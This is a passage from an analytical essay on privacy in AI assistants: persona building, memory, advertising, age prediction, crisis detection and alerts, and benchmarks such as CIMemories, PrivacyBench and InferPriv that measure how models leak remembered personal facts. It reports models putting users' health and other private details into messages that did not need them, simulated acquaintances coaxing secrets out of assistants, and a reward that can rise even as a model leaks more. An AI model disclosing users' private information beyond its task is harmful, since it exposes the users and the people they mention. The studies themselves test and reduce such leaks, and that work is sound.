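
So far, doubts about privacy haven't stopped many people from discussing sensitive matters with chatbots. Among the users that Tran and colleagues surveyed, 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, 27% had sought mental health support and 13% legal guidance, although 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive. In the experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, people whose chatbot visibly remembered them disclosed at least as much as other participants. Jin and colleagues expect users to give more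 feedback if they know a model learns from it. That may well be true of complaints about an answer's length, but it is less likely to be true of confessions.

People do hold back when they fear a particular consequence. Kaleva and colleagues found that most of their interviewees accepted the privacy risks because chatbots were useful, but questions about abortion were an exception. Interviewees were more often concerned about asking them in states that ban abortion, where participants feared prosecution. Only two interviewees considered reproductive health as a whole too sensitive for a chatbot, and both had technical backgrounds. People may become more cautious as they learn how the systems work, but two interviewees are too few to establish this. The study probably understates how much people hold back, because everyone in it had already chosen to ask a chatbot.

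People also disclose less when they expect a relative or colleague to read their chats. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes research on shared accounts in which these users left out sensitive details, edited their prompts, deleted histories or stopped using the account. *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025), an analysis of Reddit posts, also describes users who avoided direct disclosures when they discussed mental health.

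Profiling is therefore more likely to make people leave things out than to make them stop using assistants. This can still do harm. A pregnant woman who fears a lasting record might ask about a painkiller without mentioning her pregnancy, and get an answer that is unsafe for her. The people who hold back are likely to be those with the most at stake, such as someone who needs an abortion where it is illegal or who wants to know whether she has broken the law. For legal questions this is a prediction, since none of these studies measured how many people would stop asking. People who already tell an assistant what they won't tell a therapist may tell nobody if they stop telling the assistant.

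### People who never used the assistant

Marta's partner appears in her persona because she budgeted for the loss of an income, though he may never have used the assistant. Chen and colleagues report that information about such people can enter a system through users' messages, emails, calendars and documents, among other routes. One study they reviewed found that assistants could combine scattered details of this kind to infer sensitive information about people in the user's life. These people have received little attention in research. Of the 123 roles that Chen and colleagues recorded for people other than the main user, only eight were for people involved solely because a user's information described them.

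Talking about other people is often appropriate. A woman who asks a friend or a counsellor for advice about her husband has to describe him, and a doctor taking a family history needs to know about the patient's parents. Participants in Akbulut and colleagues' study discussed strained relationships and people who drained their energy, and could hardly have got useful advice without doing so.

Storing what users say about other people is different. A counsellor's notes about a husband help the counsellor to treat the wife, but an entry such as "husband drinks heavily" in an assistant's memory could turn up in a later conversation about car insurance. The husband can't see the entry, correct it or object to it, and he knows only from his wife what he is supposed to have done. Storage can also damage the relationship. In the research on shared accounts, some people's private prompts about a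 disagreement were later used against them in a direct confrontation.

A user's consent can't justify storing details about someone else, so the decision has to depend on the interests at stake. A parent who asks an assistant to remember a child's peanut allergy is looking after the child, which clearly justifies storing it. Storing an inference that a colleague is depressed, based on a request to reword an email to her, would expose her far more while benefiting her much less. A reasonable rule would let the assistant use such details in the current conversation but keep them only if the user asks and has a good reason, such as caring for the person. Otherwise, it could record the user's own need, for example "wants help with difficult conversations at home", without judging the other person.

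### Verdicts

Marta's original question is an appropriate flow of information. It would not be appropriate if she had passed on something someone had told her in confidence, or if the provider had invited the question mainly to learn about her.

A persona that contains only response preferences is justified. It saves the user from repeating herself, would reveal little if leaked, and serves her purpose in using the assistant. Asking her directly would be better, since people prefer to state their preferences themselves. The persona would not be justified if it included a preference that reveals a personal attribute, such as "wants menus suitable for pregnancy", or if the provider used her preferences to infer such attributes.

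An unrestricted persona is an unjustified breach when a provider builds it by default. The best argument for it is that an assistant that suspects a pregnancy can give safer advice about painkillers. But pharmacists have the same problem and solve it by asking. An assistant could ask Marta whether she might be pregnant when the answer matters. Her reply would be more reliable than a guess based on flats and budgets, and the provider wouldn't need to keep it. Profiling in advance lets the provider, rather than Marta, decide what is relevant. This reduces her autonomy and may discourage the frank questions that make an assistant useful. The conclusion would be different for someone who wanted a companion and had chosen a pooled memory after seeing what might be inferred from it. It could also change if studies found that asking often fails and that people come to serious harm as a result. That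 possibility is most serious for inferences about a user's age or a suicidal crisis.

When a provider trains a shared model on personas, Marta gets at most a tiny share of the improvement, and she can't withdraw her contribution once training is over. The gains that Jin and colleagues measured came mostly from preferences that many users share, so a provider has little reason to include anything else. Training on lists of response preferences is acceptable if users know about it and can easily refuse, but training on unrestricted personas is not. Even preference lists would be risky if it turned out that a model could reproduce individual users' entries. If training on personal attributes turned out to be the only way to stop a model from neglecting a minority, as with the students who needed to hear about the Pell Grant, there would be a case for asking members of that minority to volunteer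 theirs.

WildChat's visitors agreed to publication, and research on the released logs has public value. For instance, it showed that translation requests often contain personal details. Studying the logs in aggregate is therefore appropriate with respect to the visitors. However, the listed terms didn't mention linking a visitor's conversations and describing the person behind them. Nissenbaum discusses the legal scholar Jane Yakowitz's proposal to punish researchers who re-identify people in anonymised data. She adds that research depends on trust, so researchers who damage that trust also harm their own work. On that basis, the preference lists that Jin and colleagues built are defensible, because they reveal little and serve research. Personas that cover a visitor's health or beliefs would need fresh consent, which is almost impossible to get from people who had no accounts. Publishing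 personas, or trying to name the people in them, would make even the preference lists unacceptable. People whom visitors mentioned never agreed to anything, and researchers should remove their details where they can.

Passing users' information to advertisers is the clearest breach. Nissenbaum applies her three layers to targeted advertising and finds that it serves advertising networks, arguably at the expense of the people they profile. She adds that it has discriminated by race and gender, and that it can weaken the trust in online shopping that commerce depends on. Users are also far less comfortable with advertisers having their information than with the provider having it. OpenAI's system doesn't pass the information on, but it can still use memories to choose an ad. Marta told the assistant about her nausea to get advice, and using that to sell her a pram breaks the same norm even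 if the seller never learns her name. An ad for removal vans beside her question about flats is much closer to what she would expect, because it doesn't draw on her earlier conversations. If she gave specific, free consent to the use of her memories, using her own information this way would no longer be a breach.

Sharing with tools needs a different rule because users want some information passed on. A restaurant, for example, has to know about an allergy to cater for it. But assistants may send far more than a task needs. In a proof-of-concept test described in *FORGETMENOT* (2026), Google's Gemini disclosed 59 remembered attributes, or 71% of those tested, at least once in emails to outside recipients. These included treatment after a miscarriage and a person's immigration status, and none had come up in the conversation that led to the email. Sending a fact to a tool is justified when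 the user's request requires that fact, or when she has approved sending it to that recipient.

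## Does a safety purpose change the judgement?

An assistant that needs to know whether a user is pregnant can ask her. Asking works less well with a 13-year-old who gave a false date of birth to open an account, or with someone who is hiding a plan for suicide. Providers therefore infer a user's age, and whether the user is in crisis, from what people write and how they use their accounts. This is still profiling, and few attributes are more sensitive than a suicidal crisis, but its aim is to protect the user or someone else.

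### Estimating a user's age

OpenAI began predicting ages in ChatGPT in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system may consider the general topics a user discusses, the times of day they are active, how they use the account and how long it has existed. The prediction can override the date of birth a user gave. If the system estimates that someone is under 18, OpenAI moves the account to ChatGPT for Teens, which reduces content such as graphic violence, sexual roleplay and unhealthy dieting, and shows no ads.

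An adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager can prove their age by sending a live selfie or an identity document to an outside company, Persona. Persona deletes the image within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. OpenAI then stops predicting that user's age. Users can also object by email. People may therefore have to show another company their face or passport to correct an inference drawn from their chats. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who saw this as a further invasion of their privacy.

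Anthropic doesn't allow anyone under 18 to use Claude, so a user flagged as a minor can lose their account. In December 2025, Anthropic said that its classifiers, small models that scan conversations, flag users who say they are under 18. It said that it disables accounts it confirms belong to minors, and that it was developing a classifier for subtler signs of age. By June 2026, it could also require existing users to pass an age check if they showed signs of being minors, SQ Magazine reported. Anthropic can also receive age information without scanning conversations. Its *Minimum age requirement access restriction* explains that new laws in some US states require app stores to verify users' ages and share the result with developers. Users have to correct any mistake in that result with the store.

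The post *Help with age verification* (2026), on a site for blind and low-vision users of Apple products called AppleVis, shows how contesting a flag can go wrong. Anthropic had told the user by email that it had found "signals" of a child using the account, and had paused access. The face check kept failing, and the link to it was due to expire within a month. The user had also filed an appeal and was waiting for an answer. Some of the site's users may find it hard to take a suitable selfie.

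Neither one case nor the providers' own figures show how often such mistakes happen. OpenAI gives no error rate on its help page. Anthropic reports 52,000 appeals against bans in the second half of 2025, of which 1,700 succeeded, but these cover bans of every kind. The best available figure comes from The Decoder, which reported in March 2026, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI's system had classified about 12% of minors as adults. With some 100 million underage users a week, that would be 12 million people. The share of adults it classifies as minors is unknown.

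Testers at Common Sense Media, a US organisation that rates media for families, had less success triggering the system. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, found that accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, adds that testers sent about 1,000 prompts over a week, on subjects such as puberty and middle-school homework. They eventually wrote that they were 13, and ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies but did not change the account.

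The test can't establish a general error rate, because adults wrote the prompts and a week is a short history for a system that looks at patterns of use. But it suggests that OpenAI neglects the least intrusive evidence. A user's statement that she is 13 is much better evidence than the time she logs on, and using it requires no inference.

### Detecting a crisis

Anthropic also uses a classifier to detect possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm in active conversations on Claude's website. When it finds them, a banner appears with helplines and a tool for making a safety plan. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, users can dismiss the banner, and Anthropic doesn't send their conversations to the helplines. The company would rather offer help to someone who doesn't need it than miss someone who does. Under its protocol, the banner can also appear for users who are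 writing fiction about suicide or are worried about someone else.

OpenAI goes further by linking conversations, since a person might describe despair in one chat and ask an ordinary-looking question about medicines in the next. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of suicide, self-harm or an intention to hurt others. Each summary is in effect a persona limited to safety. OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time, uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and doesn't use them for general personalisation.

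In simulated high-risk cases that ran across several conversations, these changes improved the rate of safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 39% improvement could mean a rise from 50% to about 70%, or from 20% to about 28%. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factuality, which suggests that some contain errors. OpenAI doesn't describe any way for users to read or correct the summaries.

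### Samaritans Radar

In 2014 Samaritans, a charity that runs a suicide-prevention helpline in the UK and Ireland, launched Radar, a web app meant to find people in distress by scanning their tweets. As Rumbold and Wilson recount, a Twitter user could sign up and have the app monitor the public tweets of everyone they followed. It alerted the user if a tweet, or a pattern of tweets, suggested that its author "could be going through a tough time". Samaritans didn't tell the people it monitored or ask for their consent.

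The charity defended Radar by saying that all the tweets were public, so "user privacy is not an issue". Within a couple of days, members of the public had started a petition against the app, which they said collected and shared sensitive information about people's mental health. The scale of the anger surprised Samaritans, which suspended the app and took it offline permanently nine days after the launch.

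Radar's recipients were followers, who could already read every tweet. The information type changed most, because followers had previously received tweets and now received a judgement about the author's mental state. The transmission principle also changed, from a friend happening to notice a worrying tweet to Radar monitoring people continuously without their knowledge. Anyone who followed an account could sign up, so alerts could go to bullies as well as friends.

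Rumbold and Wilson argue that Samaritans wrongly treated tweeting as a waiver of privacy over whatever a program could infer, though they don't decide whether Radar violated anyone's rights. An AI provider has even less excuse for that mistake, because its users write in private. But it can help the person directly without alerting anyone else, which Samaritans could not do.

### Why most crisis flags are wrong

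Crises are rare, so even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 0.15% of 1,000,000 users are in crisis. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that this share of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. Suppose also that a detector finds 90% of the users in crisis and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. These two rates are illustrative.

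| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In crisis | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Not in crisis | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| All users | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 11,335 flags, 1,350 are right, or about 12%. For half of them to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.14%. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and compares it to testing for a rare disease.

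Human review can remove many of the false alarms. If reviewers upheld 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the wrong ones, 1,215 correct flags and about 500 wrong ones would remain, so 71% of the remaining flags would be correct. But reviewers would also dismiss 135 people who were in crisis, and they would have to read the private conversations of nearly 10,000 people who were not in crisis. Many of those 10,000 would be novelists, nurses or recently bereaved people, who have good reasons to write about death.

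Age flags are easier to get right because minors are much more common. If a tenth of users are minors, a system that recognises 88% of minors and wrongly flags 5% of adults will flag 88 minors and 45 adults in every 1,000 users, so about two-thirds of its flags will be right.

### Who finds out, and what happens next

Whether a flag that is probably wrong does much harm depends on who receives it and what they do.

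| Consequence | Who learns of the flag | Cost of a false alarm | How the user can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentler reply or helpline banner | Nobody outside the provider | An overcautious or irrelevant answer | Explain, or dismiss the banner |
| Restricted account | The provider, and perhaps an identity-checking company | Fewer features, or loss of the account | Selfie, identity document or appeal |
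| Message to a parent | Reviewers and the parent | A frightened family, and perhaps an exposed secret | Hard to undo once the parent has read it |
| Report to police | Reviewers and police | A police visit or an investigation | Appeal a ban, but the police keep what they have learned |

A gentler reply is the easiest to justify. Using a note about a user's despair in a later chat about medicines breaks the norm that keeps information within one area of life. But the note may prevent a death, and it does little harm if it is mistaken. In OpenAI's internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers written with and without safety summaries. The breach is justified as long as the provider deletes the note soon and uses it for nothing else. The same purpose would not justify an unrestricted persona, because a system can check for signs of suicide risk without recording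 a user's income or religion.

Restricting an account requires better evidence, especially if the restriction is severe. An adult placed in ChatGPT's teen version can still use most of the service while contesting the classification. A Claude user whose account Anthropic has paused loses access to the assistant and its memory, though Anthropic lets banned users appeal and export their data. Weak signals might justify the teen version, but not closing an account without offering a workable way to prove age other than a selfie.

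A message to a parent sends the inference to someone with power over the user. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes alerts to parents who have linked their account to their teenager's. When the system detects possible self-harm, a small trained team reviews the case and contacts the parents if it finds signs of acute distress. OpenAI promises to share only what the parents need to keep the teenager safe. It extended the alerts to eating disorders in August 2026 (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). For most families an alert about acute danger is appropriate, since parents are responsible for their children's safety. But a parent may be the cause of the distress, for example by threatening to throw out a gay son. Reviewers would need to check for this before sending anything, and in such a case might do better to direct the teenager to another adult.

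OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults nominate one person, who must accept, to be alerted if the system detects a serious risk of self-harm. ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation. Reviewers then decide whether to send the alert, aiming to do so within an hour. The contact learns only that self-harm came up in a worrying way, and receives no chat details. Either person can end the arrangement. The inference therefore reaches someone the user picked in advance, on terms the user knew. Radar could have worked this way if it had let people sign up to have their own tweets monitored.

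Reports to police need the strongest evidence, because police can use force and the user has no say in what they do next. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says the company notifies police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Reviewers consider patterns of behaviour over time, and the criteria are flexible enough to cover users who never mention a target, method or date. That flexibility might catch a careful attacker, but it also lets OpenAI report someone based on an inference. A threat to someone else's life can justify a report, but only when a reviewer can point to what the user wrote, and not just to a pattern.

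Reporting people who are a danger only to themselves is harder to defend. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it was not referring self-harm cases to police, out of respect for the "uniquely private nature" of conversations with ChatGPT. A month later it was considering when to contact emergency services about teenagers whose parents it couldn't reach. That exception is reasonable when there is an imminent threat to life.

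### A duty to act, and the cost to candour

Part of the case for acting is the number of people who may be at risk. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so if 0.15% of them still show signs of suicidal planning or intent, that is at least 1.5 million people a week. Some of them may have told nobody else. OpenAI cites expert guidance that social connection is one of the most important protections against suicide, and accepts some false alarms because it considers alerting a parent better than staying silent. A provider's own assistant can also make things worse. Fowler counts at least a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT fueled delusions or contributed to self-harm or suicide.

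Existing norms also support a limited duty. Crisis helplines generally keep calls confidential, but Anthropic notes an exception for an immediate and serious risk to safety, and even then responders typically try to work with the caller first. This suggests a transmission principle under which assistants keep conversations confidential unless someone's life is in immediate danger. That principle doesn't permit a provider to share a vague suspicion assembled from months of chats.

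The main argument against acting is that people in distress will stop confiding, just as fear of prosecution makes some people wary of asking a chatbot about abortion. A teenager who expects the provider to message his parents, or an adult who expects it to send the police, could say nothing, and then the provider could neither alert anyone nor offer a helpline number. It is unclear how many people would do this. The risk is much greater for reports and alerts than for gentler replies, which reveal nothing to anyone else. Providers should therefore tell users plainly what triggers an outside report, because otherwise people who would never meet the threshold may keep quiet too.

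A duty to act also justifies an information flow only if the action helps. In the Common Sense Media tests, teen accounts linked to a parent produced no alerts when testers disclosed a crisis for the first time, even in conversations lasting up to an hour. The testers received four alerts, all on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Fowler reports OpenAI's explanation that alerts can take several hours to activate on newly linked accounts, but says the failures continued well beyond that. Direct help was also unreliable. Where clinical reviewers thought a crisis resource was warranted, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of responses before the teen version launched and 23% afterwards, though it more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult.

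The Youth AI Safety Institute concludes that alerts seem to depend on accumulated history rather than on the severity of what a teenager says. Four alerts are weak evidence for this, but if the conclusion is right, OpenAI could protect teenagers better while profiling them less by having reviewers respond to a teenager's first explicit disclosure.

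## Do assistants keep what they know in its proper context?

A provider can store a fact on terms its user accepts and still reveal it to the wrong person. Suppose Marta asked her assistant to remember her anti-nausea medicine so she could check other medicines against it. Storing it breaks no norm. Later she asks the assistant to draft an email to a letting agent about a flat, and the draft mentions that she has been unwell. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) calls this contextual migration, in which information that someone legitimately holds in one context moves to another with different norms. Gemini did this in the FORGETMENOT test when it put remembered health details into emails that didn't need them. Larger tests measure how often this happens and what reduces it.

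### One memory, many tasks

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) uses ten invented users with an average of 147 attributes each, in areas such as health, finance, housing and relationships. Each user has about 46 tasks, each with a purpose and a recipient, such as negotiating a lease with a landlord. The same attribute can be necessary for one task and inappropriate for another. For example, a bank considering a loan needs to know the user's income, but an emergency room doesn't. On average, 7 attributes were necessary for a task and 84 were inappropriate.

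GPT-5 supplied these labels because people could not realistically have judged so many combinations. It played three kinds of consumer, ranging from very protective of their privacy to unconcerned about it, and the researchers kept a label only when all three agreed.

Each model then received a user's whole memory and wrote a message for each task, five times over. A second model listed the attributes that the messages stated outright. This gave two scores:

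- Violation is the share of attributes that appeared at least once in a message that should have left them out.
- Completeness is the average share of necessary attributes that a message included.

A model needs to do well on both, since one that reveals nothing has no violations but is useless.

| Model | Violation | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
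| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

The 69% for Qwen-3 is the share of attributes that turned up in the wrong place at least once in about 230 messages per user, not the share of messages that contained a leak.

Some of the leaks were blatant. One draft to a financial aid office mentioned a change in the dose of a man's blood-pressure medicine, and another to a company's benefits coordinator included the case number of an employee's divorce. Models also made the subtler mistake of sharing too much from the relevant area of life. GPT-5's messages to the financial aid office included 81.7% of the necessary financial facts, but also 14.3% of the unnecessary ones.

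### Why leaks accumulate

If each message has a probability p of revealing a certain attribute, the probability of at least one leak in n messages is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each message has a 0.25% chance of revealing an attribute, 40 messages have a 9.5% chance of revealing it. GPT-5's results followed this pattern, as it had leaked 0.1% of attributes after one task and 9.6% after 40. The total cannot fall, because nobody can undo a disclosure.

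Running the same tasks five times raised GPT-5's total from 9.6% to 25.1%. The total would have stayed at 9.6% if the model had made the same choices every time, and would have reached 1 − (1 − 0.096)⁵, or about 40%, if every attribute had the same independent chance of leaking in each run. The actual figure lies between the two, which suggests that GPT-5 leaked some attributes repeatedly and others largely by chance. A user therefore can't assume that the next draft will be free of leaks because one draft was.

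Mireshghallah and colleagues also lengthened the memory by adding more inappropriate attributes while keeping the number of necessary ones constant. Violations rose steadily, and completeness didn't improve.

These figures count every draft as a disclosure. Marta could delete the line about her health before sending her email, so the risk is greatest when an assistant sends messages by itself.

### Do privacy instructions help?

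Mireshghallah and colleagues tried three instructions on GPT-5. The strictest told it to include only the absolute minimum and put privacy above all else, while the loosest stressed that the task must succeed. Stricter wording reduced violations, but it also made GPT-5 leave out facts that the recipient needed. This trade-off came in degrees, so the researchers overstate it when they conclude that models share "everything or nothing". They explain, plausibly, that strict wording makes a model say less in general without helping it work out which financial facts an aid office needs. Letting a model reason before answering was more useful, and in a comparison of two Qwen models it reduced violations with almost no loss of completeness.

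Instructions worked better in another test. *PrivacyBench* (Mukhopadhyay, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) simulated four communities with 48 people in total and gave each person a history of messages, emails, purchases and chats with an assistant. Some of these contained secrets, such as a plan to resign, each with a list of people allowed to know it. A model playing an acquaintance then talked to the person's assistant for up to ten rounds, trying to draw the secret out.

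| Average for five models | Ordinary prompt | Prompt to protect secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed the whole secret to someone not entitled to it | 15.8% | 5.1% |
| Withheld the secret from someone entitled to it | 35.8% | 27.8% |
| Search step retrieved the secret for the wrong person | 62.8% | 62.3% |

Here the instruction reduced both leaks and unnecessary secrecy. This task may have been easier than CIMemories, because the model had to make one decision about one secret rather than sort about 90 facts for every message. But when the acquaintance asked directly, Kimi-K2 leaked more with the instruction (18.1%) than without it (14.6%).

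The last row of the table shows a weakness in the design of these assistants. Their search step retrieves documents on a similar subject regardless of who is asking. It therefore passed the secret to the model in more than 60% of the turns with someone not entitled to it, leaving the instruction as the only safeguard.

### What a message gives away without stating it

Newer models state far fewer inappropriate facts. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) repeated the CIMemories test and found violation rates of 2.6% for GPT-5.5 and 16.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates aren't strictly comparable with the 2025 figures, because the original labels were never released and *PrivacyAlign* used GPT-5.5 to generate new ones. The paper warns that this probably favours GPT-5.5, whose responses were scored against its own labels.

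A message can reveal a fact without stating it. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that books a hotel for a user with diabetes. It asks for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies, and the travel coordinator can guess from these requests that the user has diabetes.

Huang and colleagues tested this with ten invented users, ten sensitive attributes and ten routine requests about travel, meals or meetings. They excluded combinations where the request required information linked to the attribute. Another model read only the assistant's reply and was allowed up to three guesses about the sender. To allow for lucky guesses, they subtracted the rate at which this model named the same attribute when the assistant's memory contained no trace of it.

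The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of five replies revealed the attribute. The "inferred" columns include replies that stated the attribute.

| Model | Stated, ordinary prompt | Inferred, ordinary prompt | Stated, privacy prompt | Inferred, privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
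| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

With the privacy prompt, three of the five models almost never named the attribute, but a reader could still infer it in 16% to 25% of cases. With the ordinary prompt, raising GPT-6.1 Sol's reasoning effort from low to high reduced outright statements of the attribute from 18.1% to 4.9%, but reduced inferences only from 45.8% to 39.8%.

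Pregnancy was one of the ten attributes. The clues included requests for pasteurised food, non-alcoholic drinks, an aisle seat and a room near a toilet. If Marta's assistant answered a colleague who was organising a work trip, a reply with such clues could reveal to her employer a pregnancy she had told nobody about. This could happen even if the assistant's memory didn't contain the word "pregnant". When Huang and colleagues removed the names of the attributes from the stored records, GPT-6.1 Sol's replies revealed almost as much. However, those records still held strong evidence, such as purchases of insulin, and Marta's messages are much weaker evidence.

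InferPriv somewhat exaggerates the gap between stating and implying, because it counts a reply as stating something only if the reply uses a term from a fixed list. A request for a certified kosher meal therefore counts as implying that the user is Jewish, although most people would consider it close to stating it. Some users would also want the accommodation. Huang and colleagues suggest that the assistant ask whether the room has a fridge without saying why, and get the user's approval when a reply could still reveal something sensitive. This would preserve most of the benefit and take a moment of the user's attention.

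### Facts that no single conversation contains

An assistant can also reveal something it could infer only by combining memories. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who mentions the date of an appointment in one conversation and a booking code in another. A directory in a third conversation shows that the code stands for a counselling programme at a named clinic. When the user later asks for a packing list, the assistant could mention the counselling.

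The researchers wrote 288 cases of this kind and tested six memory systems with the same small model. Depending on the memory system, the assistant stated the full conclusion in at least two of three attempts in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases. When it received the original conversations instead, the rate was 22.9%. The rates were lower with the memory systems partly because they lost or failed to retrieve some of the facts, which is a weak safeguard.

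Yang and colleagues then tried five remedies. These are the results for the memory system with the highest rate of disclosure:

| Remedy | Conclusion disclosed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 20.1% |
| Instruct the model to protect privacy | 13.2% | 20.2% |
| Mask personal details in memory | 0.0% | 5.2% |
| Remove names and codes that link memories | 5.6% | 19.2% |
| Supply only the most relevant memory | 0.0% | 13.2% |
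| Have a second model edit the reply | 0.0% | 27.8% |

Removing the links between memories barely affected the completion rate, but refusals rose from 7.2% to 14.1%. Editing the reply looks like the best option, but the table makes it look better than it is for two reasons. The editor was told what each task permitted, which a real assistant would have to work out. The improvement in completed tasks also came mainly from tasks scored partly on leaving personal details out. The small model failed most tasks even without any remedy, so the results are more useful for comparing remedies than for predicting how a commercial assistant would perform.

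### Dividing memory by area of life

If people expect information to stay within one area of life, an assistant could organise its memory by area too. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version of this in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*. Assistants often receive their memories as one long list. The researchers had a model sort the list under headings such as health, finance and housing, adding headings where necessary, and changed nothing else.

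They used *PersistBench* (2026), a test that pairs memories from one area with a question from another, such as a medical memory with a question about work. When the memories were in a plain list, those from the wrong area influenced an average of 56.2% of answers across seven models. Headings reduced this influence by 8.8 percentage points and cut failures to use relevant memories from 23.3% to 20.7%. A fixed set of eleven headings reduced the influence by only 5.7 points and slightly increased these failures.

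Headings therefore have little downside, but most of the leakage remains because the model still receives every memory. Supplying only the memories that closely resembled the question reduced leakage much further, to 24.4%, but the assistant then failed to use a helpful memory 71.3% of the time.

Hannoon and colleagues found that sorting works best when a memory clearly belongs to one area. A pregnancy doesn't, because it affects a person's health, work, income and housing. The test also used far fewer memories than an assistant might collect over several years. And headings can't prevent the mistake GPT-5 made with the financial aid office, where the necessary and unnecessary facts were all financial.

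A rule based on areas can also be too strict. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) reports that participants judged a remembered disclosure by whether it was relevant to the current task, and found its use more acceptable if the assistant said where the information came from. By that standard, an assistant may mention a mobility problem when it plans a trip, even if the user first raised it in a conversation about health. Participants objected to an assistant that took a need they had mentioned for one task and applied it to every task. Some kept separate accounts to prevent this.

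### Training models to follow norms

Another approach is to train the model itself. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a method that uses about 700 invented examples. The model reasons about what is appropriate to share, writes its answer and receives a reward:

reward = (necessary facts included / all necessary facts) − (inappropriate facts included / all inappropriate facts)

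A single score of this kind can rise even when a model leaks many more inappropriate facts. In a task with 7 necessary facts and 84 inappropriate ones, as in CIMemories, including one more necessary fact adds 1/7 (12/84) to the reward, while leaking 11 inappropriate facts subtracts only 11/84, so a model that did both would increase its reward.

*It Takes Two* (2026) separates the two aims. The model first writes reasons why each necessary fact belongs in the answer and why each inappropriate fact doesn't. One copy of the model then receives the reasons for sharing, and another receives the reasons for withholding. Training moves the original model towards both copies at once. In effect, its target for each token is proportional to

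(probability from the sharing copy)^½ × (probability from the withholding copy)^½

Suppose the sharing copy gives a token a probability of 0.5. If the withholding copy also gives it 0.5, the combined score is 0.5. If the withholding copy gives it only 0.02, the combined score falls to 0.1, so a token needs a high enough probability from both copies to remain likely.

These are the results for a Qwen model with four billion parameters:

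| Measure | Before training | Single reward | Two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld the inappropriate facts | 58.1% | 69.0% | 85.2% |
| Included the necessary facts | 65.8% | 63.0% | 64.1% |
| Did both | 36.2% | 45.2% | 55.3% |
| CIMemories violation after 48 tasks | About 26% | About 21% | Under 5% |

The improvement is large and reduces usefulness only slightly, but the model still failed almost half of the tasks in the third row. Its training examples also had clear labels for what to share, which real conversations lack.

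*It Takes Two* proposes as an ideal that a model should write the same message it would have written if the inappropriate facts were not in its memory. This would also prevent implied disclosures, because the message could give a reader no clue to the facts. Training made the model's wording depend less on those facts, but the scores in the table count only facts that appear in the answer, so they don't show how the model would do on a test like InferPriv.

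Later training can make a model worse at protecting private information. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) trained models on 3,000 office tasks in which an assistant used whatever emails and files seemed helpful without asking. None of the examples violated anyone's privacy, yet the models' accuracy fell by an average of 70% in relative terms on PrivacyLens, which tests whether agents share private information appropriately, and by 15% on CIMemories. Models trained on the same tasks with an assistant that asked permission first lost less than 1.5%. Training on empathetic conversations also reduced PrivacyLens scores by 20% to 24%, but scores on a standard safety test changed by at most 2%, so a developer who ran only that test would have missed the decline.

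This matters for personalised alignment, which aims to make models more attentive to the user. Goel and colleagues found that adding irrelevant personal details to the training prompts made the damage worse. Jin and colleagues also put a persona in their training prompts, but it was relevant to the answers, so it may not have the same effect. Developers who train on personas should test whether doing so causes this damage.

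### Do these tests measure contextual integrity?

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu reviewed nine earlier works that applied contextual integrity to language models and concluded that none applied it fully. Eight equated privacy with another goal, such as preventing leaks of sensitive data, sharing as little as possible or obeying the law. All nine used a substitute for social norms, usually legislation or people's stated preferences. Neither is reliable. For example, photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate their privacy. None used Nissenbaum's three-layer evaluation to assess whether a norm was legitimate. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also warned that rewording a question can change a model's judgements.

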